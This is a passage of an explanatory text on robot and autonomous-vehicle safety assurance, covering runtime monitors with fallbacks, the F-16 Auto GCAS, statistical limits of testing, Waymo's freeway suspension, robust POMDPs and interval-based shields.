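The monitor also has to allow for what may happen before its next check. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds, and the main controller can accelerate at 0.5 m/s². By the next check, the robot may have moved 10 cm closer and sped up to 1.05 meters per second, and it would then need 1.10 meters to stop. The monitor should therefore switch when the robot is about 1.21 meters from the stairs. A common way to set this margin, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the set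 of recoverable states based on how fast the state can change and the time between checks.

The fallback comes too late if the state is no longer recoverable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. An error about the brakes can also make the fallback too late. If a wet floor reduces the robot's braking to 0.25 m/s², it needs two meters to stop, so braking at 1.21 meters is too late.

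For vehicles that cannot simply stop, the fallback can be a safe circle for an airplane or a safe orbit for a spacecraft.

The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 over Arizona, and the jet went into a dive. Its automatic collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, constantly predicts whether a recovery maneuver would still clear the ground. The system leveled the wings and pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers wanted it to wait until it had less than 1.5 seconds to spare, so that it would not interrupt pilots unnecessarily. One pilot thought a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

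The guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback run correctly in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that a fault in the operating system can crash them and leave the robot unprotected.

Like any filter, the monitor also needs enough information about the state. Suppose an action is safe in one state and dangerous in another, and the sensors cannot distinguish them. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved that in this case, for any run-time check, the probability of approving the action in the dangerous state plus the probability of blocking it in the safe state is at least 1.

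### How much can clean trials show?

Suppose a robot fails each independent trial with probability p. The probability that it never fails in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is greater than 3/n, this is less than e⁻³, or about 5%. So if the robot completes n trials without failing, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n.

To show that a robot fails less than once in a million trials, engineers need about three million trials without a failure. At ten minutes each, these would take one robot 57 years of continuous operation, or 100 robots about seven months. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million.

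Some safety targets are far too strict to verify by testing alone. Hobbs and colleagues cite a commercial aviation standard that defines "extremely improbable" as a probability of one in a billion. If this means per flight hour, showing it by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions in which people will use the robot. If a robot slips whenever the floor is wet, a million trials on dry floors will not reveal the problem. Trials in a simulator are similarly limited, because they test the robot only in the world its designers modelled. If engineers change the software, the old trials count only if the engineers can show that the change does not affect safety.

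### Driverless cars on freeways

Driverless cars can collect far more data than a laboratory robot, but even a long record provides little evidence about rare events. If a fleet had driven 100 million miles without a particular kind of accident, the 3/n rule would give only an upper bound on its rate of about one per 33 million miles.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways. The department called their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). One car had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had allowed them: the San Francisco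 Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

A low overall crash rate would not rule out such problems, because an average over all miles can hide poor driving in a rare situation. If one mile in 10,000 ran through a construction closure, and crashes were 100 times as likely there as elsewhere, the overall crash rate would be only about 1% higher. Injury statistics also leave out any car that enters a closure and endangers workers without hitting anyone.

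### Errors in the model

A proof about a model applies to the real robot only as far as the model is accurate. Badings and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. A car does not reach exactly the same speed every time it accelerates with the same force, and taking more measurements does not remove that variation. But if engineers know only that the car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kg, they can reduce the uncertainty by weighing it more accurately.

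A single probability in a model can hide this lack of knowledge. Suppose the corridor robot's 80% accuracy comes from a test in which 80 of 100 readings were right. The 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy is 71% to 87%. With the controller that counts to a lead of three, the robot reaches the dock with probability 0.991 if the accuracy is 80%, but only 0.961 if it is 71%, so it falls more than four times as often.

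A robust POMDP gives a range for each uncertain probability. The planner looks for the policy with the best worst case, as if an opponent chose the probabilities from these ranges. In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the first can't be lower than 0.6.

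Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, proved that robust POMDPs are equivalent to partially observable stochastic games, so the opponent can be treated as an actual player. These games have two players and chance outcomes, and each player may see only part of the state. In the construction, each step becomes two turns: the robot chooses an action, then the opponent chooses one of the extreme sets of probabilities that the ranges allow. In the example, the opponent chooses either 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.8 and 0.2. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives 0.7 and 0.3, and other odds give the other values in between. Latha and colleagues also translate games with alternating turns back into robust POMDPs.

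Both translations preserve the probability of every possible total reward, apart from a constant scaling factor, so they work for designers who want to limit the worst outcomes as well as those who care only about the average.

Planning for the worst case does not avoid undecidability, because an ordinary POMDP is a robust POMDP in which each range contains a single number. Latha and colleagues' results for expected rewards follow the same pattern as those for ordinary POMDPs. The threshold problem is undecidable without a time limit and PSPACE-hard with one, but an algorithm can still approximate the best worst-case discounted reward.

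Robust planning may be harder than ordinary planning even when the robot sees its state. Latha and colleagues proved that it is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm, even if the allowed probabilities form a convex set and the probabilities for each state and action are independent of the others. Badings and colleagues nevertheless state that robust planning takes polynomial time under these conditions.

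### Shields that allow for wrong probabilities

Scarbro and Mangal build a less rigid shield by estimating a range for each sensor probability from labeled data, then calculating the lowest and highest beliefs consistent with the robot's readings. The shield allows an action if the probability that it is safe is above a threshold even in the worst case.

In their example, the robot's belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. It then gets a reading that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new belief in state 1 is

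(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it with a threshold of 0.5 but not with one of 0.6.

The ranges also keep the shield from treating a misreading as impossible just because it never occurred in the data. After 1,000 tests without that misreading, the 95% range still allows a probability of up to 0.37%. The runway model has 16 states and 16 readings, so it has 256 sensor probabilities. To be 95% sure that all 256 ranges are right, engineers can give each range a confidence of 99.98%, which makes the ranges wider and the shield stricter.

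The guarantee weakens quickly over time. If every allowed action is safe with probability at least 0.95, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 36% over 20 steps (0.95²⁰) and less than 1% over 100 steps. The robot's actual probability of staying safe may be much higher.

In 200 simulated runs on the runway model, the aircraft failed in 25.5% with this shield and got stuck in another 21.5% because the shield blocked every action. With a shield that used single estimates instead of ranges, it failed in 35.5% and got stuck in 15.5%. On a grid with obstacles, using ranges reduced failures from 16% to 6% but increased the share of runs in which the robot got stuck from 52% to 80%. Both comparisons use the threshold that gave each shield the fewest failures. The method was too slow for the two largest models, which had 82 and 344 states.

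Ranges can correct for inaccurate numbers in a model, but not for a state or event that the designers left out. If the model of a building has no glass doors, a robot may drive into one even though its shield works exactly as proved. Trials in the real building can reveal such an omission, but only if the robot meets the hazard. If it meets a glass door on average once in 10,000 trips, the chance of meeting none is 37% over 10,000 trips and 5% over 30,000.
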